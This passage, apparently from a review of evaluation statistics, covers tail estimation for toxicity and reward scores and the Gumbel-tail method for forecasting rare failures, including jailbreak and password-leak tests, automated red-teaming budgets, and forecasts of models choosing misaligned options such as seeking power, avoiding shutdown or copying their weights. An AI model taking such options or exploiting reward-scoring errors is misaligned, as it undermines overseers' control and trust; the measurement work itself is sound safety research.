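For pairs that passed, a difference in γ counted only if it was larger than 0.1 and the two confidence intervals didn't overlap. No pair met all the conditions, but three results looked like discoveries during the analysis.

The first was the gap in the 2,000-prompt pilot between a model, Qwen2.5-3B, and a copy that Zhou had perturbed by adding random noise to the input embeddings (the numbers that represent each word inside the model). At the 95% threshold, γ was 0.69 for the clean model and 0.97 for the noisy one, a gap of 0.28. The fits passed the Anderson–Darling test comfortably. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a gap of only 0.009. Calculating the standard error in the pilot would have shown that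 sampling error alone could easily produce a gap of 0.28, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.26 with 100 excesses and γ this high.

The second false positive was the high γ. On the probability scale, all four models appeared to have very heavy tails at the 95% threshold, with γ between 0.9 and 1.2, although the Anderson–Darling test rejected three of the four fits. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds and raised the threshold to the 99% quantile, the estimates of γ fell to between −0.18 and 0, and all four fits passed the test.

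Zhou blames the fact that probabilities can't exceed 1. This bound clearly matters for Mistral-Nemo, where 14% of the scores above the 99% quantile were over 0.9. That pile-up produced a γ estimate of −1.01 on the probability scale, close to the value for a uniform distribution. But the high estimates at the lower threshold probably have another cause too. Most toxicity probabilities were tiny, with a mean of about 0.003 for Qwen, and for small probabilities the log-odds are nearly the same as ln p. If ln p has an exponential tail with scale s, then p has a Pareto tail with γ = s until it gets close to 1. A light tail in log-odds can therefore look heavy in probabilities even without a pile-up at the bound.

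The third appeared when Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds on the log-odds scale. The estimates for Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 with non-overlapping confidence intervals, but only at the 97% threshold. The pair passed the first four checks but failed the fifth because Qwen's estimate changed too much at the neighbouring thresholds. Someone who had tried only the 97% threshold could have published the difference as a finding.

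Zhou also gives a formula for the number of excesses each model needs before a difference Δγ is detectable:

m ≥ 2·(z_{α/2} + z_β)²·(1 + γ)²/(Δγ)².

The two z values are normal quantiles that set the false-alarm rate and the chance of missing a real difference. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, they are 1.96 and 0.84. With γ near zero, detecting a difference of 0.1 then takes about 1,570 excesses per model, or 31,400 prompts at the 95% threshold. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes four times as many prompts, about 125,600. A higher γ also requires more excesses. At 0.9, Qwen's value on the probability scale, detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 5,700 per model.

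Zhou's 30,000 prompts give about 1,500 excesses at the 95% threshold, slightly fewer than required. The full set of conditions is also stricter than the simple test behind the formula. On simulated data with 1,500 excesses, Zhou's two final criteria detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials. For a true difference of exactly 0.1, the detection rate never rose much above 46%, because about half of the estimates fall below the 0.1 cut-off by chance.

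The negative result is weak evidence that the tails are alike. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had averages similar enough to test the question. At the 99% threshold, their γ values differed by 0.095, just below the cut-off, and their intervals overlapped. That threshold leaves about 300 excesses per model, fewer than the 500 that the third check requires, and Zhou chose it after seeing which fits passed.

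The fifth check is also strict for samples of this size. Even if two models had perfect generalized Pareto tails with γ near zero, sampling noise alone would make at least one of them fail the check about half the time, with 900 excesses at the 97% threshold and 300 at the 99% threshold. Zhou describes the tolerance as heuristic. It protects well against false discoveries, but it also rejects many real ones.

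Using a second scorer did not improve the fit. Zhou rescored the same completions by how improbable their words were under another language model, a score with no upper bound. The Anderson–Darling test rejected the generalized Pareto fit for every model at all three thresholds tried. The highest scores came from computer code, website boilerplate and stray end-of-text markers, so the tail mixed different kinds of text.

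The study covers one set of prompts, two scorers and four fairly small models. It includes no real example of a true difference passing the checks, so it can't show how often one would. It does show that sampling noise, the choice of scale and the choice of threshold can each produce a difference in γ large enough to publish.

### How heavy are the tails of reward models?

Most other measurements of tails in this field concern reward models, which are supposed to give high rewards to good answers. Researchers worry that some answers get extreme rewards by mistake, and that training then makes such answers more common.

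Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed why the tail matters. Developers usually penalise the trained model for moving away from the original one, using a measure of distance between distributions called KL divergence. Suppose training raises the probability of answers with reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds roughly c to the average reward, however large t is. If S(t) is the probability of such answers under the original model, the penalty is about

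(c/t)·ln((c/t)/S(t)).

With an exponential tail, S(t) = e^(−t), the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the penalty stays near c. But the logarithm grows much more slowly with a Pareto tail, so the penalty shrinks towards zero as t rises. A model's average reward can then become arbitrarily large with almost no penalty, and its answers need not improve if the extreme rewards come from scoring errors.

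To test whether real reward models behave like this, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two reward models, one based on Pythia-1.4B and the other Starling-7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama-7B-chat. Pythia's rewards for random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's for the Llama text. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, with a Hill estimate of about 0.20 at the highest scores and an outlier in one of the plots. An exponential tail can easily produce a Hill estimate of 0.17, so 0.20 alone is only weak evidence of a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the reward models are consistent with light tails.

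They also searched directly for token sequences with very high rewards, since random sampling seldom reaches the far tail. The best sequence they found had a reward of 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the base model. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, but would require a KL divergence of 13 nats because the sequence is so improbable under Llama. A heavy tail would allow larger gains at a much smaller divergence. However, they tested only one search method on one reward model, and a better search might find a sequence that raises the average reward more for the same divergence.

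An estimate of γ can't fully settle the question either, because a tail can be heavy even when γ is zero. Kwa and colleagues call a tail heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential, and the lognormal distribution, which has γ = 0, meets that definition. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory using tails that fall roughly like exp(−x^θ), which count as heavy when θ is below 1. For a tail of exactly this form, the level that one case in n exceeds is (ln n)^(1/θ). Going from one in a thousand to one in a million multiplies that level by 1.4 when θ = 2, by 2 when θ = 1 and by 4 when θ = 0.5, although γ = 0 in all three cases. The paper's experiments impose heavy tails on the rewards or attack the reward model, so they don't show how common such tails are.

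More recent measurements look at the answers to one prompt at a time. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, drew 1,024 answers to each of 500 prompts and estimated a separate tail for each prompt. Their rewards have a maximum of 1, so they applied the Hill estimator to the gap 1 − r between each reward r and the maximum:

κ̂ = (1/m)·Σ ln((1 − rₘ₊₁)/(1 − rᵢ)).

In the notation used here, γ = −κ. They call a tail heavy when κ is large, meaning that many answers score close to the maximum, which is almost the opposite of the term's usual meaning. The estimates varied widely between prompts. Their rule gives m = 32 for 1,024 answers, which makes the sampling error about 18% of each estimate. They warn that the estimator becomes noisy with fewer than 50 answers and can give misleading estimates when the reward distribution has several peaks.

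In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used a much larger collection, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem and a language model, and scored the answers with six reward models. They report that extreme-value distributions fit the rewards for Pythia-12B's answers to competition mathematics problems reasonably well by the Anderson–Darling test. Correct answers had higher rewards on average, but the rewards of incorrect answers often had a larger variance.

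That difference in spread can matter even when γ is the same. Suppose correct and incorrect answers both have normally distributed rewards, so γ is zero for both, and a system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Yano and colleagues show that the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, c stands for correct and w for wrong. If correct answers average one point higher but incorrect ones have a standard deviation 0.25 larger, this happens at about 3,000 answers. Beyond that, generating more answers tends to make the chosen one worse.

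Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, checked whether the highest rewards go to correct answers. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt, and compared the four highest-scoring answers with the average one. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top four were at least as likely to be correct as the average answer. They were less likely to be correct in the other six, all of which involved writing code.

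The spread of the highest rewards predicted these failures poorly. When Gui and colleagues used it to predict where generating fewer answers would help, it scored 0.355, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Checking the correctness of the top four answers on separate data scored 0.983. Similarly, a well-fitted tail of risk scores describes how often high scores occur, but an evaluator has to examine the highest-scoring cases to find out whether they are closer to failure.

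## Forecasting the worst deployment inputs from an evaluation set

Elicitation probabilities avoid part of this problem, because a high score means, by definition, that the model often fails on that input. In their Gumbel-tail method, Jones and colleagues measure these probabilities on a small evaluation set, fit a straight line to the ten highest, and extend the line to forecast the worst inputs in a much larger deployment.

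### The method step by step

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of the m inputs in the evaluation set.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and give each an exceedance frequency S. The highest score gets 1/(m + 1), the second highest gets 2/(m + 1), and so on.
4. Fit the line log S = aψ + b by least squares. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
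5. To find the score that one input in n exceeds, set S = 1/n and solve for ψ. This gives Q = −(log n + b)/a.
6. Convert the result back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

For step 5, Equation 5 in the original paper mistakenly has log n − b instead of log n + b. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct form. They also worked out the rule in step 3 by comparing it with a published plot, because Jones and colleagues don't state it.

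The ten highest scores run from about the one-in-100 level to the one-in-1,000 level with 1,000 evaluation inputs, and from about one in 10 to one in 100 with 100 inputs. The line is therefore fitted to scores that span only a factor of ten in frequency, however large the evaluation set is.

One fitted line gives forecasts of all three quantities defined earlier. The forecast worst-query risk for n inputs is the probability from step 6. To forecast behavior frequency, the evaluator finds the n at which that probability reaches the threshold τ and takes 1/n. The aggregate-risk simulation uses the line only for inputs rarer than one in m.

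### A worked example

Suppose that one input in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.001, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.01. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −15.58.

| Share of inputs above this level | ψ | −log p | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −1.93 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.53 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.12 | 3.07 | 0.046 |
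| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.72 | 2.05 | 0.13 |

In the third column, −log p falls by a third each time the inputs become ten times rarer. This always happens when ψ follows a straight line, because adding a constant to ψ multiplies −log p by a constant. So −log p follows a power law in n. The probability grows tenfold at first, then by a factor of 4.6, then by 2.8, and it can never pass 1.

The misprinted formula would give 0.99 instead of 0.046 at the one-in-10,000 level, so the sign matters a great deal.

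The same line can be used to forecast behavior frequency and aggregate risk. It reaches p = 0.5 at about one input in 47 million, so that is the forecast behavior frequency for a threshold of 0.5. The worst 1 in 1,000 inputs have an average elicitation probability of about 2.5%. A deployment of 100,000 inputs would contain about 100 of them, and they alone would give a 92% chance of at least one failure, even though the forecast elicitation probability for the single worst input is only 13%.

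Even a perfect line can't predict the worst input exactly, because the worst input depends on which inputs happen to arrive. If the line in this example were exactly right, the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 inputs would fall between 8% and 30% in nine deployments out of ten.

### Why the tail might be a Gumbel tail

The method is named after the Gumbel distribution, one of the three limits for the maximum of a large sample. The Gumbel is the limit for distributions with a tail index γ of zero. Jones and colleagues argue in an appendix that elicitation scores should have this type of tail, and that such a tail gives a straight line.

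The second step is ordinary algebra. A Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β has the survival function

S(x) = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β).

When x is large, ε is small and 1 − exp(−ε) is close to ε. Taking logarithms gives

log S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β,

which is a straight line with a = −1/β and b = μ/β.

Only the maximum of r scores has to follow a Gumbel distribution, not the individual scores. The chance that all r scores stay below x is (1 − S(x))^r, which is close to exp(−r·S(x)) when x is high. Setting this equal to exp(−ε) gives S(x) ≈ ε/r. The line for individual scores therefore has the same slope as before, and its intercept changes by −log r.

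The case for a Gumbel limit is weaker. It rests on the earlier analogy with training, where the prediction error is an average of −log p. Jones and colleagues compare drawing more inputs and keeping the worst one to doing more optimization. On this view, −log p for the worst of n inputs should follow a power law in n, and ψ should rise linearly with log n.

The analogy to training is imperfect because training changes the model at every step, while drawing more inputs only samples more of a fixed distribution. The shape of that distribution depends on the model and on how people or other models write the inputs, and we can learn little about either from the analogy. Jones and colleagues present it as intuition, and the evidence for the method has to come from the accuracy of its forecasts.

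### Forecasts of misuse

The largest set of tests used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained to help with any request generated the 100,000 queries for each question. The tests excluded queries that contained the answer's key word, to imitate an attacker who doesn't already know the answer.

The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. Tests of worst-query risk and aggregate risk used the probability of one dangerous sentence, and tests of behavior frequency used the probability of that sentence's key word. Evaluation sets had 100 to 1,000 queries. Deployment sets had 10,000 to 90,000, or up to 500,000 for aggregate risk.

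As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the ψ scores in the evaluation set and calculated the highest score expected from n draws. They call this the log-normal method, because −log p is lognormal when ψ is normal. A normal distribution also has γ = 0, so both methods assume the same type of limit. The main difference is that the baseline uses the whole evaluation set, mostly unremarkable inputs, while the Gumbel-tail method uses only the top ten scores.

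The table gives the average error of each method in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk (1,000 evaluation queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error in forecasting worst-query risk was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, but 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. In a summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues report that 86% were within a factor of ten, but that figure is for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

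The Gumbel-tail method did much better with a larger evaluation set. With 100 queries, its average error on worst-query risk was about 2.0, not far below the baseline's 2.4. With 1,000 queries, its error fell to 1.3, while the baseline barely improved. This is probably because the top ten of 100 inputs are not very extreme, so they may not show the shape of the far tail.

The error changed much less with the size of the deployment. With 1,000 evaluation queries, it was 1.3 for 10,000 deployment queries and 1.2 for 90,000. This comparison is rough because each batch of 100,000 queries yields up to nine separate pairs of evaluation and deployment sets at the smaller deployment size, but only one at the larger.

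The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release an unsafe model, while one that is too high leads to unnecessary caution. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, whose underestimates were often larger. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the Gumbel-tail forecasts tend to be too high.

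The gap between the methods was widest for behavior frequency. In the worked example, the forecasts at the one-in-10,000 and one-in-100,000 levels differ by less than a factor of three in probability but by a factor of ten in frequency. Small errors in the forecast probabilities in the tail therefore cause large errors in how often inputs are predicted to cross a threshold, and the baseline's moderate underestimates led to frequency errors of several thousandfold.

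Jones and colleagues repeated each of these frequency forecasts with 1,000 randomly chosen evaluation sets. Averaging the forecasts on a log scale cut the Gumbel-tail error from about 0.8 to about 0.4, so about half of the error came from which queries happened to be in the evaluation set. A real evaluator has only one evaluation set, so they can't reduce the error this way.

To simulate larger deployments for aggregate risk, they sampled with replacement from the same 100,000 queries. This slightly underestimates the true risk for deployments above 100,000, because no simulated query can be worse than the worst of the original 100,000. The average error rose only a little with deployment size, from 1.1 for 10,000 queries to 1.4 for 500,000.

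### Counting any correct answer

In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues allowed for other wordings of the same information. They sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as a failure if it contained the key word anywhere. This criterion is closer to what an attacker wants, although a harmless answer could also contain the word.

The test used 10,000 queries and deployments of 1,000 to 10,000. It included only cases where no query in a first trial of 100 had an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more, since a developer who had already seen such a query would not need a forecast.

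The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. The log-normal baseline could not run because too many queries had no failures, so the comparison forecast was the highest elicitation probability in the evaluation set, which gave an error of 0.47. When only the deployment set contained a query with an elicitation probability above 0.5, the Gumbel-tail method correctly predicted that it would 75% of the time.

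The error of 0.17 is not comparable to the 1.7 in the main tests, because the sampled probabilities were much larger. Large probabilities limit how far a forecast can overestimate them. If the worst input has an elicitation probability of 0.5, for example, no forecast can be more than 0.3 orders of magnitude too high. Forecasts of behavior frequency have no such limit, and their average error was 0.76, about the same as in the main tests.

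Since only the top ten scores affect the line, Jones and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could save samples by dropping an input once its score is unlikely to be in the top ten. They also suggest importance sampling, which *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* later used to supply the probabilities for such forecasts.

### Forecasts of misaligned choices

A second set of experiments involved ordinary users rather than attackers. Jones and colleagues wanted to know whether any of the system prompts that businesses write might lead a model to make a bad choice. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales, medicine and education, in various tones and levels of detail.

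They also used 107 questions, each with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. In 41 questions the misaligned answer gave the model more power, in 33 it kept the model from being shut down or changed, and in 33 it moved the model's weights or important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the misaligned answer. Each forecast was for the worst system prompt for one question.

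Here the Gumbel-tail forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.05 in probability (not orders of magnitude), compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the true value 24% of the time, compared with about 90% for the baseline.

When some prompt in the evaluation set has already made the model prefer the misaligned answer, the highest probability is above 0.5 and the forecast has less room to go wrong. A developer would need the forecast for the questions where no evaluation prompt has done so. On those questions, the Gumbel-tail method's error was 0.14 and the other method's was 0.18, a much smaller gap than in the average over all questions.

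They also combined the answers to sets of ten questions into a single score for each system prompt. Neither method was clearly better on these scores. The baseline had a slightly smaller error in probability (0.06 against 0.07), but the Gumbel-tail method had a smaller error in orders of magnitude (0.10 against 0.14).

The Gumbel-tail method again did much better at forecasting behavior frequency, the share of system prompts that make the model prefer the misaligned answer. Its average error was 1.05 orders of magnitude, against 4.10 for the other method. However, the questions were few and synthetic, and a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

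### Dividing a red-team budget

Automated red-teaming uses one model to write attacks on another. A red team with a fixed budget may have to choose between many attacks from a cheap model and fewer, better ones from an expensive model. Jones and colleagues tested whether they could use their forecasts to make this choice.

The cheap model was Claude 3.5 Haiku and the expensive one was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much. For example, the red team could afford 50,000 queries from Haiku or 5,000 from Sonnet. It first saw 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, fitted a line to each set, and chose the model with the higher forecast at the number of queries the budget would buy.

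Across 223 combinations of budget, price and evaluation size, the forecasts were right about which model was better 63% of the time. Choosing the same model every time would have been right at most 54% of the time. When the two models' worst queries differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts' accuracy was 79%.

The choice is a useful test because a forecast can have a large error and still rank two options correctly. But the errors in the two forecasts may not cancel. The forecasts tended to be too high, by more the further they extended. For the same budget, the Haiku forecast extends to 10 to 100 times as many queries as the Sonnet forecast, which could bias the choice towards Haiku.

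### Which tail the line describes

Each elicitation probability is conditional on one input, but the line describes how these probabilities vary across the pool of all inputs. Its forecasts are therefore quantiles of an unconditional tail.

In the misuse tests, each pool contained the queries that one model wrote about one question. In the tests of misaligned choices, each pool contained the system prompts for one two-option question. Fitting a separate line for each question is a simple form of conditioning, but within a pool the same line covers every kind of input.

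The difference matters when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the line in the worked example comes from traffic that is 10% Welsh, and that only Welsh inputs reach the high scores. If one input in 100,000 exceeds a given high score, then one Welsh input in 10,000 exceeds it. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 inputs is therefore 13% for Welsh speakers, compared with 4.6% for all traffic. If the Welsh share doubles, every high score becomes twice as common, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 inputs from all traffic rises from 13% to 16%.

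### Conditions the tests did not cover

In all of these experiments, the evaluation and deployment inputs came from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that developers can approximate this by using past traffic or a small beta test. But the experiments did not test what happens when attackers adapt to the model or when people find new uses for it after release. A developer could refit the line as live traffic arrives, which would help with gradual changes but could not predict a new kind of attack before anyone had tried it.

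The tests also stopped at deployments about a thousand times larger than the evaluation set, because checking a forecast requires scoring every deployment input. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a log-log plot. But going from 1,000 inputs to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, and their tests with 1,000 evaluation inputs covered fewer than three. Over the longer range, a slight curve in the plot that had little effect in the tests could cause a large forecasting error.

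Finally, Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for their forecasts. They leave that to later work, along with checking which of the three extreme-value limits fits each data set. The intervals would often be wide. With only the ten highest scores, even the most efficient estimate of how fast the score rises with log n has a standard error of about a third of its value. Suppose the worked example has the right one-in-1,000 level, but the rise in score for each tenfold increase in n is off by a third in either direction. The forecast for 100,000 inputs then ranges from 7% to 21%, which may be precise enough to act on, but the estimated share of inputs with an elicitation probability above 0.5 ranges from one in 3 million to one in 10 billion.

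Such an interval would cover only sampling error. It would still depend on the line being straight and on the evaluation set containing the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method's forecasts on toxic prompts from real users were too low for all eleven open models they tested.

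## How curved tails and rare kinds of input distort forecasts

A forecast from the Gumbel-tail method can be wrong for three reasons. The evaluation set's highest scores depend partly on luck, the true tail may curve away from the fitted line, and deployment may contain a rare kind of input that the evaluation set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum derived a formula that separates these sources of error:

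forecast − highest deployment score ≈ noise + curvature − missing kind.

A positive total means the forecast is too high. The noise can be positive or negative, but its average is usually positive. The sign of the curvature term depends on which way the tail bends. The term for missing kinds of input, which Schwarzer and Niekum call occupancy, can only make the forecast too low. The formula assumes that evaluation and deployment inputs come from the same distribution.

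A useful unit for these errors is the tail's slope, the amount the score rises when inputs become e (about 2.7) times rarer. In the previous section's worked example, this unit is 0.18 on the −log(−log p) scale.

### Noise in the highest scores

The forecast would still be noisy even if the tail were exactly straight. The highest of 44 scores is usually near the one-in-45 level, but chance could put it at the one-in-20 or the one-in-200 level, and the evaluator can't tell which. This uncertainty is the same for every continuous score distribution, because the share of inputs that score above a randomly drawn input is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. In slope units, the noise therefore has the same distribution for every model. That distribution depends only on how many top scores the evaluator uses, how much larger the deployment is than the evaluation set, and how the evaluator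 assigns frequencies to the scores.

Jones and colleagues warn that forecasts from ten scores are sensitive to the particular evaluation set. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that with ten top scores, 44 evaluation inputs and 891 deployment inputs, the root-mean-square noise is 3.2 slope units. A straight tail rises by only ln(891/44) ≈ 3.0 units between those two sizes, so the typical error is as large as the rise the evaluator is trying to forecast.

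Using more of the top scores reduces this noise, but a larger evaluation set does not if the deployment grows in proportion and the evaluator still uses ten scores. For straight tails with a given spread among the scores used, using 50 top scores instead of ten cut the mean squared error by a factor of about 4.6, while increasing the evaluation set from 250 inputs to 4,000 changed it by at most 4%.

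### Why the usual plotting positions push the forecast up

Statisticians call the exceedance frequency that an evaluator gives each top score its plotting position. They usually name the Gumbel-tail method's rule, i/(M + 1) for the i-th highest of M scores, after Weibull. *Plotting positions close to the exact unbiased solution* (2014) shows that most published rules have the form

(i − A)/(M + 1 − 2A).

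Setting A = 0 gives the Weibull position, and A = 0.44 gives a rule Gringorten published in 1963 for Gumbel-distributed data. According to *Diagnostic Tools for Extreme Value Regression Models* (2026), the best choice depends on the type of plot.

The Weibull position for the top score is 1/(M + 1), which is exactly the chance that one more input would beat all M earlier ones. But the Gumbel-tail method uses the logarithm of the frequency, and averaging logarithms gives a different result from taking the logarithm of an average. If the top score is half as common as expected, its true position is 0.69 further out on the log scale, but if it is one and a half times as common, its position is only 0.41 closer in. On average, the top score therefore belongs further out than the Weibull rule places it.

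The table shows the effect for 44 inputs, using −log(frequency), so larger numbers mean rarer scores.

| Rank of the score | Weibull position | Average true position |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 3.81 | 4.37 |
| Second highest | 3.11 | 3.37 |
| Tenth highest | 1.50 | 1.54 |

The Weibull rule places the top two scores 0.69 apart in log frequency, but the average distance between them is 1. The scores therefore seem to rise faster with rarity than they do, so the line is too steep and its forecasts are too high. The regression steepens the line further because Jones and colleagues predict log frequency from the score and then solve for the score. This gives a steeper rise than predicting the score from log frequency, unless the points lie exactly on a line.

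With ten top scores, the average forecast is too high by 0.8 slope units when the deployment is 10 times larger than the evaluation set, by 1.5 when it is 100 times larger, and by 2.3 when it is 1,000 times larger. If the true tail in the earlier worked example, with 1,000 evaluation inputs and 100,000 deployment inputs, were exactly the line given there, the worst deployment input would have an elicitation probability of about 16% on average, but the average forecast would be about 24%. Both averages are taken on the transformed scale.

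Schwarzer and Niekum found several ways to remove this bias. The table gives the results in slope units for 44 evaluation inputs, 891 deployment inputs and ten top scores.

| Method | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull positions, with the line read at the one-in-891 level | +1.0 | 10.4 |
| Same line, read at about the one-in-420 level | 0 | 7.3 |
| Scores regressed on their average true positions, with the line read at the average position of the worst deployment input | 0 | 6.9 |

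Gringorten's rule is a simpler fix, with an average error of −0.18 at these sizes. None of these corrections removes most of the noise. Among forecasts that shift and scale with the scores, even the best possible one from the top ten scores has a mean squared error of 5.1.

This upward bias is a poor safety margin, because any one forecast can still be far too low. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of Schwarzer and Niekum's paper, described the bias as favorable to safety. The revised paper argues that it is unreliable, and that a developer who wants a margin can add one to an accurate forecast.

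### Tails that bend

The Gumbel-tail line is exact only for an exponential tail. The forecast is too high for a lighter tail, which flattens out below the line, and too low for a heavier tail, which bends upwards. The following table shows what happens if an evaluator extends a line through the true one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 levels to the one-in-100,000 level, with no sampling noise.

| Distribution of scores | One in 100 | One in 1,000 | Forecast for one in 100,000 | True level |
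|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1.017 | 0.99999 |
| Normal | 2.33 | 3.09 | 4.62 | 4.26 |
| Exponential | 4.61 | 6.91 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Lognormal | 10.2 | 22.0 | 45 | 71 |
| Pareto, γ = 0.5 | 10 | 31.6 | 75 | 316 |

The normal and lognormal distributions both have γ = 0 but produce forecast errors in opposite directions, so an evaluator who knows only that γ is zero can't tell whether the forecast is too high or too low.

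For these two distributions, the curvature term becomes small relative to the noise as the evaluation set grows, because the tail gets straighter further out, but the set may have to be very large. On an exponential tail, the score rises by the same amount with each tenfold step in rarity. For the lognormal, it rises 1.64 times as much from the one-in-1,000 to the one-in-10,000 level as over the previous tenfold step. Two steps later, at the one-in-a-million level, the ratio is still 1.5.

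A Pareto tail never gets straighter, however far out the evaluator starts. With γ = 0.5, each tenfold increase in rarity raises the score by 3.16 times as much as the one before. With a uniform distribution, the score rises by only a tenth as much each time. Schwarzer and Niekum's formula describes the tail by its slope and bend at the top of the evaluation set, which is enough only if the bend becomes small compared with the slope as the set grows. For Pareto tails and tails with an upper limit, the bend stays in proportion to the slope, so the formula leaves a remainder unexplained at every evaluation size.

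They measured this remainder in simulations with 5,000 evaluation inputs and 50,000 deployment inputs. It was within 0.05 slope units of zero for exponential and lognormal scores, but about −0.7 for a Pareto distribution and +5.7 for a uniform one. The noise at these sample sizes averages only +0.8. A generalized Pareto fit can follow such tails because it estimates γ instead of fixing it at zero, but this reintroduces the large sampling errors described earlier.

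### A kind of input that the evaluation set missed

A better curve or better plotting positions cannot help when the evaluation set contains none of the inputs that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum designed their secret-password test, which they call the password game, to have this problem. All but 0.32% of the prompts came from four families of jailbreak templates. The rest ended in strings of text that a computer search had optimised to make the model leak the password.

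An evaluation set of 44 prompts contains 0.14 of these optimised prompts on average, while a deployment of 891 contains 2.9. The chance that random draws put none in the evaluation set and at least one in the deployment set is

(1 − 0.0032)^44 × [1 − (1 − 0.0032)^891] ≈ 0.87 × 0.94 ≈ 0.82.

So about four times out of five, the line describes only the template prompts, and an optimised prompt may then be far above it. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, prompts from the mildest template family never had a leak probability above 0.7%, while optimised prompts exceeded 50% for 25 of the 40 passwords. The forecast of the highest leak probability had a root-mean-square error of about 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of nearly 60.

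A larger evaluation set solves this problem, but the forecast can get worse before it gets better:

| Evaluation inputs | Expected number of the rare kind | Chance of none | What the ten highest scores contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0.14 | 87% | Usually only common kinds |
| 312 | 1 | 37% | Common kinds, often with one or two of the rare kind |
| 935 | 3 | 5% | A mixture |
| 31,200 | 100 | Almost zero | Only the rare kind, if it scores far above the rest |

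One or two rare inputs can change the slope of the fitted line a lot. Suppose an evaluator has 44 scores. Nine of the ten highest are between 1.5 and 3.1, and the tenth is 8.8 because it belongs to a rare kind. If the nine are evenly spaced along an exponential tail, the Gumbel-tail line forecasts 18.2 for the worst of 891 inputs. Refitting without the rare input gives 5.5. If the rare kind always scores around 9, the first forecast is about twice the true value and the second is well below it.

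Calibration, in which the evaluator learns a correction from past forecasts, cannot solve the problem either. Two evaluation sets with the same common inputs give the same forecast, even if their deployments contain different rare inputs. The correction can adjust for the average gap between forecasts and outcomes, but not for the difference between the two deployments.

### How often forecasts are too low on real prompts

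To test forecasts outside constructed examples, Schwarzer and Niekum used 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. The risk score was the probability that the first token of a model's reply was on a list of offensive words. They tested eleven models from two open families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and repeated each forecast 200 times with new random evaluation and deployment sets.

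With 44 evaluation prompts, the median forecast was too low for every model at some of the deployment sizes tested. The table shows how many times higher the true worst probability was than the forecast.

| Family | Smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) | 8, 46, 26, 26, 28, 19 |
| Gemma 3 (270 million to 27 billion) | 55, 5, 34, 160, 246 |

These factors come from the deployment size at which each model's forecast did worst, so they overstate the error at a typical size. They show no consistent trend with model size. They also don't identify the cause of the error, because either a smooth heavy tail or a rare kind of prompt would put the highest deployment scores above the line.

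Forecasts for other WildChat scores were mostly too high. With 5,000 evaluation prompts and deployments ten times larger, the average forecast was too high for the reply's length, its toxicity as rated by a classifier, and the average improbability of its tokens, but too low for the reply's total improbability.

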